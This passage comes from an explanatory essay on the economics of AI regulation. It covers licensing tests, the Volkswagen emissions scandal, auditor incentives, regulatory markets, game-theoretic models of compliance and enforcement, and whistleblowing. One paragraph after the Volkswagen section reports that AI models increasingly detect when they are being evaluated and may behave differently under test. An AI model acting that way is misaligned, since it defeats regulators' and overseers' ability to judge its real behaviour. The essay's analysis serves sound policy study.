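The paper's first simulation fits this reading. Three banned systems each produce the same three results with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, but in a different order. A provider that mixes the systems equally produces each result one-third of the time. A regulator that compared the provider with each banned system separately granted it a licence, because the evidence matched none of them. A regulator that also banned every mixture gave the provider no reason to enter. The first regulator could tell the mixture from all three banned systems, so it was wrong to grant the licence only if the mixture was harmful, though Singh and colleagues see it as having been tricked.

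### Why long checklists are vulnerable

Regulators often require a system to pass several tests, and Singh and colleagues warn that the combination can be unsound even when each test is sound. A provider breaks the rule if it fails any one test, so the rule's set of failures is the union of the tests' sets. Even if each of those sets is convex, their union usually isn't.

Longer checklists can make this worse. Suppose a rule has ten tests with a pass mark of 80%, and a provider has ten models. Each model scores zero on a different test and 100% on the other nine. If the provider picks a model at random for every question, it scores 90% on each test and passes. With two tests and two such models, it would score only 50% on each and fail.

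Whether this matters depends on what the test measures. A translation service that is right nine times out of ten may be good enough, but a model that helps one in ten people who ask how to make a weapon is not, even if its average is above the pass mark. A 99% pass mark would stop a mixture of ten such models, though an honest provider would also struggle to meet it.

The other two experiments tested whether suitable licences could separate good systems from bad ones. One used Waterbirds, a photo dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water. A model trained normally often relies on the background instead of the bird. A second model was trained to do well on its worst group of images, which makes this less likely. After 300 images used to set up the test, the second model's licence rose to the cap of 250, while the first model never earned back its fee of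 15. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

In the last experiment, which was about fairness, providers had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions below 0.6. The licence measured this by comparing pairs of people, one from each group, which exaggerates the gap. If a provider favours 10% of one group and 60% of the other, the true gap is 0.5, but the two people in a random pair get different decisions 58% of the time. The licence therefore kept out non-compliant providers but also some compliant ones, which began to take part only at a gap of about 0.45. Both experiments used simple simulated markets, so they are weak evidence about how a company with lawyers and a large budget would respond.

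### Volkswagen's cars on the road

All of this assumes that the evidence comes from the product that customers will use. Volkswagen broke that assumption for about six years.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used on-board equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work, and the results came out in May 2014. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, met the US limit for nitrogen oxides on rollers in a laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so a diesel car could evidently comply there.

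The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 announced a recall of about 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested updated cars the following May and found that they still polluted too much. The two agencies then made clear that they wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

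On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested on rollers, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On 18 September the EPA published its accusation, which covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

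The official test missed Volkswagen's cheating for years because the company knew exactly what the test involved. People Volkswagen hadn't hired discovered it by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary use. The scandal shows that a product can pass a mandatory test for years while exceeding the limit many times over on the road. We can't infer from one scandal how often firms cheat, especially since successful cheating stays hidden.

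In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The law had allowed heavy penalties all along, but they deter little if a firm thinks nobody will check its cars on the road. Volkswagen had admitted the cheating when the agencies threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, which they could do without taking any cars off the road. The European Union also changed the test in response to the scandal. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

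AI models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently under test, but an AI developer may not have intended its model to do so, or know that it does. A penalty for deceiving the regulator would then not address the problem. The bet-like licence could help, because Singh and colleagues allow the regulator to keep collecting evidence while a service is in use, but only if the model responds to the regulator's questions as it would to anyone else's.

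### Paying auditors who find nothing

A tester also needs a reason to test thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators oversee AI companies. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) calls these regulators auditors.

In the model, thorough auditing costs an auditor 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless auditing costs nothing and catches nobody. The government can't see whether an auditor is thorough, but companies can see this before they choose how safe to be. The government can either pay auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies, or pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive.

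With a reward of 1.2, the auditor's payoffs are as follows.

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never behave safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, which matters most, a thorough auditor makes the companies behave, so it catches nobody and never collects a bounty, however large. With the vigilant incentive, a thorough auditor keeps its reward because there was nothing to miss, while a careless one loses it. The reward only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile.

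Bova and colleagues simulated fifty auditors and fifty companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. With bounties, the market settled on careless auditors and unsafe companies wherever companies needed a deterrent to behave safely. Vigilant incentives produced many thorough auditors, along with some careless ones. As the second row shows, thorough checks stop being worthwhile for auditors once companies behave safely out of habit, and standards then slip, as in the inspection game.

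The result depends on the government finding out what the auditors missed, and the payoffs in the table assume that it always does. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a careless auditor in the first row keeps 1.2 × (1 − m) on average. Thoroughness is more profitable only if this is less than 0.2, so m must be above 83%. Doubling the reward to 2.4 lowers the threshold to about 42%. A government with little ability to monitor companies itself would therefore have to pay auditors generously, and Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs strong public monitoring as well as private monitoring.

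The model also assumes that every company the auditor catches has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. A caught company racing against one safe rival still has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Bova and colleagues consider a complete ban unrealistic for a company with a strong market position, and point out that Microsoft kept operating in the same markets after losing antitrust cases. But real officials sometimes relent, so even the milder penalty may not always be imposed.

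More detection isn't always better, either. In the model, skipping safety work speeds up development, and society gains from the speed if the risk is low enough. With the penalty above, a detection rate of about 60% came closest to deterring companies from skipping safety work only where society was better off with that work done. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies that posed little risk. Private auditors did better on this measure because they stopped investing where they couldn't change what companies did. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, which in the model must test even low-risk products thoroughly.

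### Letting developers choose their regulator

The private regulators in this model come from a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published in 2019. In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to industry takes decisions about values away from elected officials. They want governments to set the outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars, and to license private firms that work out how to achieve them. Every company under the regime would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would audit the regulators against the outcomes it had set.

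Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better ways of testing, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. They also hope a private regulator could hold licences in many countries, so each government would not have to build its own expertise.

But the regulators would compete for the companies they regulate. Suppose a developer earns 100 if its model passes, and the model has a 60% chance of passing with a strict regulator and a 95% chance with a lenient one. The lenient regulator is worth 35 more to the developer, so the strict one would have to charge 35 less to win its business, even though careful testing probably costs more. A strict regulator's reputation might make up some of the difference if customers value it.

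LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that recent American proposals for private bodies to certify AI systems have a key flaw, which is that developers would typically choose and pay their certifier. Auditors in Illinois will face a similar temptation to be lenient, since the developer picks them and they will want to be hired again the next year. Connecticut has gone furthest with certification. Its AI law sets up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such bodies. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't shield it completely. The sanction is the ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit, so a certificate is of little use to a company that doesn't expect to be sued.

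*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing* also warns that market pressure on private regulators could lead to a race to the bottom. It proposes a licence that changes with the outcomes people experience, using the same betting method as Singh and colleagues. The aim is a separating equilibrium, in which models that serve public welfare are treated differently from models that harm it. If a licence's value depends on what happens after release, a lenient regulator's approval is worth less to developers because it can't protect a model with a bad record.

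This should work best for harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as wrongly refused loans. It works much less well for rare disasters. A model with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster has about a 95% chance of causing none in five years, and by then its licence would have grown. Someone also has to enforce the smaller licence once outcomes turn bad.

A workshop on regulatory markets identified similar gaps. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that governments still need clear safety goals and stronger technical expertise to oversee the private regulators, and that the market needs licensing systems and insurance. The government must also be willing to remove a regulator that approves everything, even if that leaves many companies without a valid certificate.

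## What do models of AI regulation find once compliance is a choice?

Models of AI regulation differ mainly in what they take as given. The simplest models assume a fixed rule that everyone obeys. Some let developers cheat but fix the chance of detection. Others also let regulators neglect their work. In the models with the least restrictive assumptions, companies can leave the country, or their conduct can lead the regulator to choose a different rule. Allowing someone to refuse reverses some of the results that hold when everyone obeys.

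### A standard that everyone obeys

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; since published in PNAS) studies an AI product that two companies build in turn. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
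2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer pays to bring the model up to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, and the product goes on sale.

Either company can pull out, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer brings safety up to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25, spends 0.25² = 0.0625, and keeps 0.1875. If a rule requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the developer can stop doing safety work because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway.

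| | No rule | 0.49 for the specialist | 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.38 would be worse, because final safety would fall to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety. In an example with three specialists that includes performance as well as safety, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

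The last column shows why a stronger rule on both companies can help them. Each company receives only half of the revenue from its safety work, so both do too little. They would gain by promising each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would break its promise. A binding rule forces both to do more, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. The companies gain only if customers pay more for safer products, which they may not do when the harm falls on somebody else.

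Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for non-compliance. If the specialist could ignore the 0.49 rule after the developer had done nothing, it would raise safety only to 0.25 and earn 0.0625, compared with 0.005 for complying. So it complies only if it expects a penalty of at least 0.058. If the expected penalty is smaller, the developer can't rely on the specialist to meet the rule. Doing nothing would earn the developer 0.125, so it goes back to its original effort and final safety returns to 0.5, which means the weak rule does harm only when the authorities enforce it.

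Under the strong rule, by contrast, the specialist gains by not complying. Once the developer has reached 0.5 as required, the specialist can stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer then earns 0.125, less than it would with no rule. A developer that doubts the authorities will enforce the rule on specialists therefore has reason to oppose it, even though the developer would benefit if specialists complied.

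### Cutting corners in a race

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies race over many rounds to be the first to build a dominant AI system, and they can cheat by skipping safety precautions. A safe company pays for precautions in each round. An unsafe one saves this cost and moves faster, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The authorities may also detect it and take away its income for that round. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's previous move.

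In a short race, the prize for winning matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner, and an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If we ignore the small sums, a company's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

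Two safe companies share the prize. An unsafe company beats a safe rival and finishes sooner, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, but the company has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize. Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

Han and colleagues simulate a hundred companies that learn mostly by imitation instead of working this out. A company compares itself with another and has a 50% chance of copying it if they earn the same, or 73% if the other earns 10 more. Occasionally, a company tries a strategy at random. Over time, safety becomes the usual strategy if safe companies would earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between the two.

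| Risk of disaster, at 1.5 times the speed | Better for the companies as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safety | Safety |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Cutting corners |
| Below 0.33 | Cutting corners | Cutting corners |

For a speed advantage of s, the upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3s) and the lower one is 1 − 1/s. The upper boundary is about two-thirds even when the speed advantage is tiny, because the fastest company takes the whole prize however small its lead. Safety therefore spreads on its own only when cutting corners would probably ruin the company.

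At a risk of 0.7, universal safety is already an equilibrium, because a company that cut corners alone would expect to earn 45 instead of 50. But it tends not to last. In an evenly split population, unsafe companies would average about 34 and safe ones 25, so once enough companies have experimented with cutting corners, the rest follow. Starting safe and then copying the rival doesn't help, because the unsafe company still wins the race. With more than two competitors, the middle zone grows and the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears.

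Detection hardly matters in the short race because the penalty is weak. A company that the authorities catch loses its share of an income of 4 for that round and can still win a prize worth 100 per round. If the authorities could disqualify it instead, with the same effect on its payoff as a disaster, a 45% chance of disqualification would be enough to make safe behavior spread at a 60% risk of disaster.

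In a long race, detection and the income from each round matter more. Han and colleagues find that companies in such a race can be too careful, and that less monitoring would sometimes raise welfare. But they measure welfare by the companies' average payoff. In one extension, a disaster also hurts rival companies, but the model still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

Their payoff table also seems to omit the risk of disaster for a company that copies an unsafe rival, even though that company cuts corners for almost the entire race. With no monitoring, this omission makes the copying strategy spread at any risk above 0.25, although cutting corners is better for the companies as a group up to a risk of 0.5. Including the missing risk raises the 0.25 threshold to 0.5, which removes the excessive caution when there is no monitoring. Excessive caution can remain where monitoring is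 moderate and the risk is low.

### Regulators who need a reason to enforce

Han and colleagues fix the chance of detection, so nobody in their model decides whether to look for cheats. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, give regulators that choice. Users either adopt an AI system or stay away, developers comply or cheat, and regulators enforce or do nothing. Members of each group copy those in the same group who do better. In their main example, the payoffs are:

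- A user gains 4 from a safe system. An unsafe one brings less, or does harm.
- A developer earns 4 if the user adopts its system. Complying costs 0.5, and a cheat loses 1.5 if the regulator enforces.
- A regulator receives 4 if the user adopts. Enforcing costs 0.5, and punishing a cheat costs another 0.5.

In the basic version, regulators receive the payoff of 4 whether they enforce the rules or not, so they stop enforcing them. Developers then cheat, and users don't adopt the systems unless even unsafe ones are worth using. Raising the fine has no effect because regulators never impose it.

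Alalawi and colleagues then give regulators a reward for each cheat they catch. Suppose the reward is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of punishment, and all users adopt. Regulators then do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers cheat, and developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce. Behaviour cycles for the same reason that neither side could settle on a fixed choice in the inspection game.

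An average of two-thirds of developers comply and a third of regulators enforce over a full cycle. As in that game, a larger fine reduces enforcement but not cheating. The reward has the same weakness as the bounty for auditors that Bova and colleagues rejected, since it pays nothing once deterrence works. If unsafe systems harm users, there may be no cycle, because users never adopt AI from many starting points.

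The result improves when users can see whether a regulator does its job and adopt only if it does. A lazy regulator then saves 0.5 and loses 4. From the equations, universal compliance lasts if two conditions hold:

- The fine is larger than the cost of complying (here 1.5 against 0.5).
- The regulator's income from adoption is larger than the cost of enforcing (here 4 against 0.5).

If enforcement costs 5, the second condition fails. Behaviour may then cycle if unsafe systems are still useful and the reward for catching cheats is high. If unsafe systems harm users, the market collapses, with no adoption, compliance or enforcement.

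Even when both conditions hold, a market without trust can remain without it. If no users adopt AI, a regulator gains nothing by enforcing the rules, and it starts to benefit only when about an eighth of users are ready to adopt. A new regime may therefore need public money until users have learned to rely on it.

Few regulators work like the one in this model. Legislatures fund most regulators and might not cut the budget of a lax one. A regulator funded by AI sales would also want to hide bad news from users, but in the model it can't, because users always know whether it enforces the rules.

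### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play this game with the same payoffs. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles. Each player read a description of the game and chose without communicating with the others. Games lasted either one round or ten. Enforcement cost 0.5 or 5, and an unsafe system either lowered the user's payoff by 0.4 or raised it by 0.8.

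The two language models often produced different results. In one-round games with expensive enforcement, users played by GPT-4o mostly did not adopt when they had to decide without knowing the regulator's reputation. When they could act on that reputation, the three players tended towards adoption, compliance and enforcement. With Mistral Large, the players tended to cooperate when the reputation was hidden, and mostly ended up with no adoption, no compliance and no enforcement when users could act on it.

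The ten-round games were inconclusive. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral's cooperated less at first and more later. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or an aggressive developer, the games with both language models mostly ended with no adoption, no compliance and no enforcement.

This result is weak evidence about how firms behave. Replacing one language model with another reversed it with the same payoffs, so something other than the incentives caused the reversal. Regulators played by GPT-4o tended to enforce even at a cost of 5, which left them with −1 when users adopted, instead of the 0 they would have got by doing nothing. A language model loses nothing by repeating this mistake, whereas a company that kept making it would run out of money.

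Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models were partly repeating descriptions of regulators and AI companies in their training text. The study is more relevant to what might happen if companies or agencies let language models make such decisions for them, and Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating governance in this way. Even for that purpose, the models in the study, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, are now old.

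### Companies that can leave

Unlike the models so far, the game in Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* includes a second country. A government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers at home. The government can tolerate this evasion or extend its law to cover what companies do abroad.

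Google Books is one of their examples of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and offered the service to Europeans without facing European liability for the scanning. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a government's response. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the Act extended the law to data American companies hold anywhere.

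Lancieri and colleagues assign no payoffs to their game, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer earns 50 in a country, complying costs 20, and moving its training abroad to evade the law costs 5. If the government tolerates the move, the developer keeps 45. If the government extends the law to cover it, the developer has to comply and keeps 25. Complying from the start leaves it with 30, so it evades only if it thinks the chance of toleration is above one in four. If complying cost 60, the developer would rather withdraw from the country than comply, but it would still try evasion first if it thought the chance of toleration was above one in ten.

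Evasion may be rare because companies expect governments to respond. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, withdrawal, or some companies complying while others evade.

When several countries regulate, a company can share its gains from evasion with a country that keeps its rules weak. In the example, the developer gains 15 more from tolerated evasion than from complying, so it can offer a host country up to 15 in jobs and taxes. In a shorter account of the work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold accuse technology companies of capturing Ireland's privacy regulator to block enforcement of EU law. They expect AI rules to stay fragmented, with occasional cooperation between countries.

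### When a company's conduct changes the rule

In the game of evasion, companies shape rules by choosing where to work. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models another way to shape them, by releasing a new technology. In this model, a regulator chooses the market rules that best serve its goal, given the technologies that two competing players could use, so a new technology can change which rules it chooses even if nobody ever uses that technology.

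Suppose the regulator wants two companies to earn similar amounts. Under rules A, both earn 50. Under rules B, the first earns 55 and the second 45, so the regulator chooses A. The first company then releases a tool that would change the earnings under A to 70 for itself and 30 for its rival, but is useless under B. The regulator switches to B, nobody uses the tool, and the first company earns 55 instead of 50.

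In one of the paper's bargaining examples, a release of this kind raised one player's payoff to 0.52 and lowered the other's to 0.46. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, the regulator's earlier choice of rules was no longer the best after 43% to 53% of releases. One possible remedy in the paper is to let the regulator ban technologies at the same time as it chooses the rules.

A developer might do something similar by publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, since a rule limiting access to it would then have little point.

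*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn how close they can go to the legal limit, partly by copying one another, while the regulator revises the rule in response. A regulator that learned by simple trial and error reduced the harm but kept changing the rule. The simulation doesn't estimate any real market, and the firms influence the rule only through the regulator's response to their behavior.

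No 2026 model yet seems to include AI developers lobbying for a rule, challenging it in court or helping to draft it. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), for example, keeps the audit fixed and has no explicit regulator. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still treat it as an open question how to include changing laws in models of people and AI systems.

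Existing models could be extended to include lobbying over the rules. In Laufer and colleagues' game with equal shares, the rule that lowers safety raises the developer's payoff by 0.0575 and lowers the specialist's by about 0.18, so a single specialist would outbid the developer to stop it. But a developer may supply hundreds of specialists and gain from each of them, while every specialist would like the others to pay for the campaign against the rule.

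### Results that depend on the payoffs

In these models, companies respond to the enforcement they expect. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer stops its safety work because it expects the authorities to enforce the rule on the specialist. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, developers ignore a fine that no regulator has a reason to impose, and in Lancieri and colleagues' game, they move abroad if they expect the government to let them. In each model, some regulation does more harm than no regulation, but the reasons differ, so this isn't a general argument against weak rules.

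Many of the other results change when one payoff does.

| Result | Assumption behind it | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| A weak rule on specialists lowers safety | Specialists always obey | Ignoring the rule costs a specialist less than 0.058 |
| Cutting corners spreads at a 60% risk of disaster | The winner takes the whole prize | A safe company that comes second keeps more than a quarter of the prize |
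| Enforcement comes and goes in cycles | Regulators gain only by catching cheats | Users abandon AI when regulators are lax |
| Compliance lasts when users watch the regulator | Enforcing costs 0.5 | Enforcing costs 5 |

The second row matters for AI because the market may have room for several successful developers. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races, whereas open and proprietary AI models can coexist and serve different customers.

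The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, and Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real-world evidence. In their model, compliance lasts only if the fine exceeds the cost of complying, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation may well be too low for that. Attentive users wouldn't make up for a low fine in the model, because they judge the regulator, not the developer.

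## Which features help a licensing or evaluation regime last?

When a legislature designs a regime, it can influence firms' expectations of enforcement, because it decides which penalties the regulator can impose, who else may act, and what happens if nobody does.

### Starting with small sanctions

A regulator that can only withdraw licences will overlook a late report, because closing a firm would be too harsh a penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to suspending the licence and then withdrawing it, and moves back down once the firm complies. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better when firms know that harsher penalties can follow.

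Smaller sanctions are easier to carry out. The minister with three years left in office relents because withdrawing a licence would leave the public worse off by 200, compared with 98 if she relents. Suppose she can instead order the firm to take its new model off the market until the tests are finished, while customers go back to the previous version. If that leaves the public worse off by only 30, she will do it, and the firm will lose much of what it gained by releasing early.

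The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the government order a developer to shut down a model, uses the same idea. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a model or disabling one capability to suspending the model or shutting it down. Developers might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. A backup also makes harsher sanctions more credible. If having one means the public loses 50 rather than 200 when the firm closes, the minister would rather withdraw the licence than relent.

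A gentle start may let the first breach go unpunished. Suppose the regulator only warns a firm the first time it catches it, and withdraws its licence the second time. At a detection rate of 0.25, a firm complies once it has been warned, because another breach would put its licence at risk. But until the warning it gains 100 a year with no risk of a penalty, which is worth about 308 in present value. Gentle first steps therefore suit breaches that are easy to detect and do little damage. The first skipped safety test may cause a disaster, so the regulator needs the power to start with a harsher response. Braithwaite later described starting with the mildest response as a presumption that regulators can override.

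The enforcement pyramid is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2009, Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory on Australian businesses that the competition regulator had investigated, and found only limited support. Volkswagen is a more encouraging example, because it admitted cheating when regulators withheld approval for the next year's cars, but it is only one case.

### More than one enforcer

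If four regulators decide independently and each carries out its threat half the time, at least one will impose a penalty 94% of the time. That is above the 89% needed in the licence example at a detection rate of 0.25. But if one president can call off all four, the chance stays close to 50%.

Adding similar enforcers can make enforcement less likely. Suppose an enforcer that sues a developer loses 10 points from the political trouble, and every enforcer gains 30 points if any of them stops the breach. A lone enforcer will sue. Two enforcers would each prefer that the other did it, and in the equilibrium where each decides at random whether to sue, nobody sues one time in nine. With five enforcers, nobody sues about one time in four. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

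Extra enforcers help more when each one benefits from taking action itself, as an elected attorney general does from a popular lawsuit. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio, in the November elections. How much those officials can do about AI developers depends on their states' laws and on whether Congress leaves those laws in place.

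Having many enforcers also risks excessive punishment. If five states can each fine a firm 400 for the same breach, one honest mistake could cost it 2,000, and the firm may prefer to leave.

### Employees who know

Penalties don't deter a breach that nobody discovers, and often only employees know about it. Suppose twenty engineers know that their company skipped a test, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 18%, which is below the 22% needed to deter the firm in the licence example. If legal protection raises each engineer's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to 33%.

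The best-known evidence on whistleblowing comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission did. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. A likely reason is that health-care fraud often cheats the government, and US law gives people who report such fraud a share of the money recovered. This suggests that rewards matter as well as protection. The prospect of getting her salary back may not be enough to persuade an engineer to report wrongdoing if she stands to lose millions in unvested shares.

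California's SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so most of a developer's staff have to rely on general whistleblower law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

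A company can reduce the risk of a report by telling fewer people. If only five engineers know about the skipped test, the chance of a report falls from 33% to 10%. Automation could have the same effect. Advocates of regulation in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) warn that AI systems are doing more of the developers' work on their own. If AI agents run the tests, there may be hardly anyone to report a skipped one.

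### Suppliers that can refuse

A developer needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than software, and it buys or rents them from a small group of companies. A regulator that can't see what happens inside a training run could require those suppliers to turn away customers without a licence.

A supplier usually gains less from a breach than the developer does. Suppose a developer would gain 100 from an unlicensed training run, and a cloud company would earn 30 by hosting it. At a detection rate of 0.25, deterring the developer takes a penalty of 400, while deterring the cloud company takes only 120. But if the developer offered the cloud company its entire gain on top of the usual fee, the cloud company would earn 130, and the penalty would have to be 520. Penalizing suppliers therefore works best when such payments are hard to hide.

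American export controls on chips are the closest existing example. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A data centre may also need a licence to start using chips it already has for such a customer. The House has passed a bill that would extend licensing to remote access, so that companies couldn't avoid the controls by renting chips abroad.

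These extensions respond to the basic problem that a chipmaker doesn't know who its customers' customers are. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys heavily from Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he had been unaware of any such diversion. If the allegations are true, the controls failed at a point that Nvidia either couldn't see or didn't examine closely.

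Suppliers can also compete with the companies they supply. Amazon rents out computing power and develops its own AI models, so it might have to decide whether to cut off a competitor. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would ban companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

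### An industry body under supervision

American stockbrokers largely write and enforce their own rules, but under government supervision. Every brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that can fine members, suspend them or bar them for life. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes that Congress create a similar arrangement for AI. The largest developers would have to belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body that all except xAI have joined. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. The forum would set rules on matters such as minimum testing periods, and could suspend a model that a member released without completing the tests. A new federal agency would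 have the final say, and could perhaps sue if the forum failed to act.

Under this system, a developer couldn't weaken its safeguards on its own, as it can under SB 53. Rules could still change quickly, because minor FINRA changes take effect on publication and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. This is risky in AI, since a developer could release a model under a weaker rule before the agency reversed it. A safer version would let the forum tighten rules immediately but loosen them only after approval.

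Supervised self-regulation has failed before. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud and afterwards set up an office for whistleblowers.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas thinks a small membership would be easier to watch, although he accepts that it concentrates power. A small membership also makes collusion easier. In the example with ten firms and two investigations, every firm earned more if all of them broke the rule, and regular meetings would give them a chance to agree to do so.

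The American nuclear industry offers some hope, because it set up its own safety body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of that body, explains that operators pressed one another to be careful because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. An AI disaster might have the same effect on developers. But AI developers gain when a competitor is delayed, while most electricity companies at the time did not, because they had regional monopolies.

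The United States now has something closer to self-regulation without the supervision. President Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House office overseeing the voluntary September accord has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### When the regulator is late

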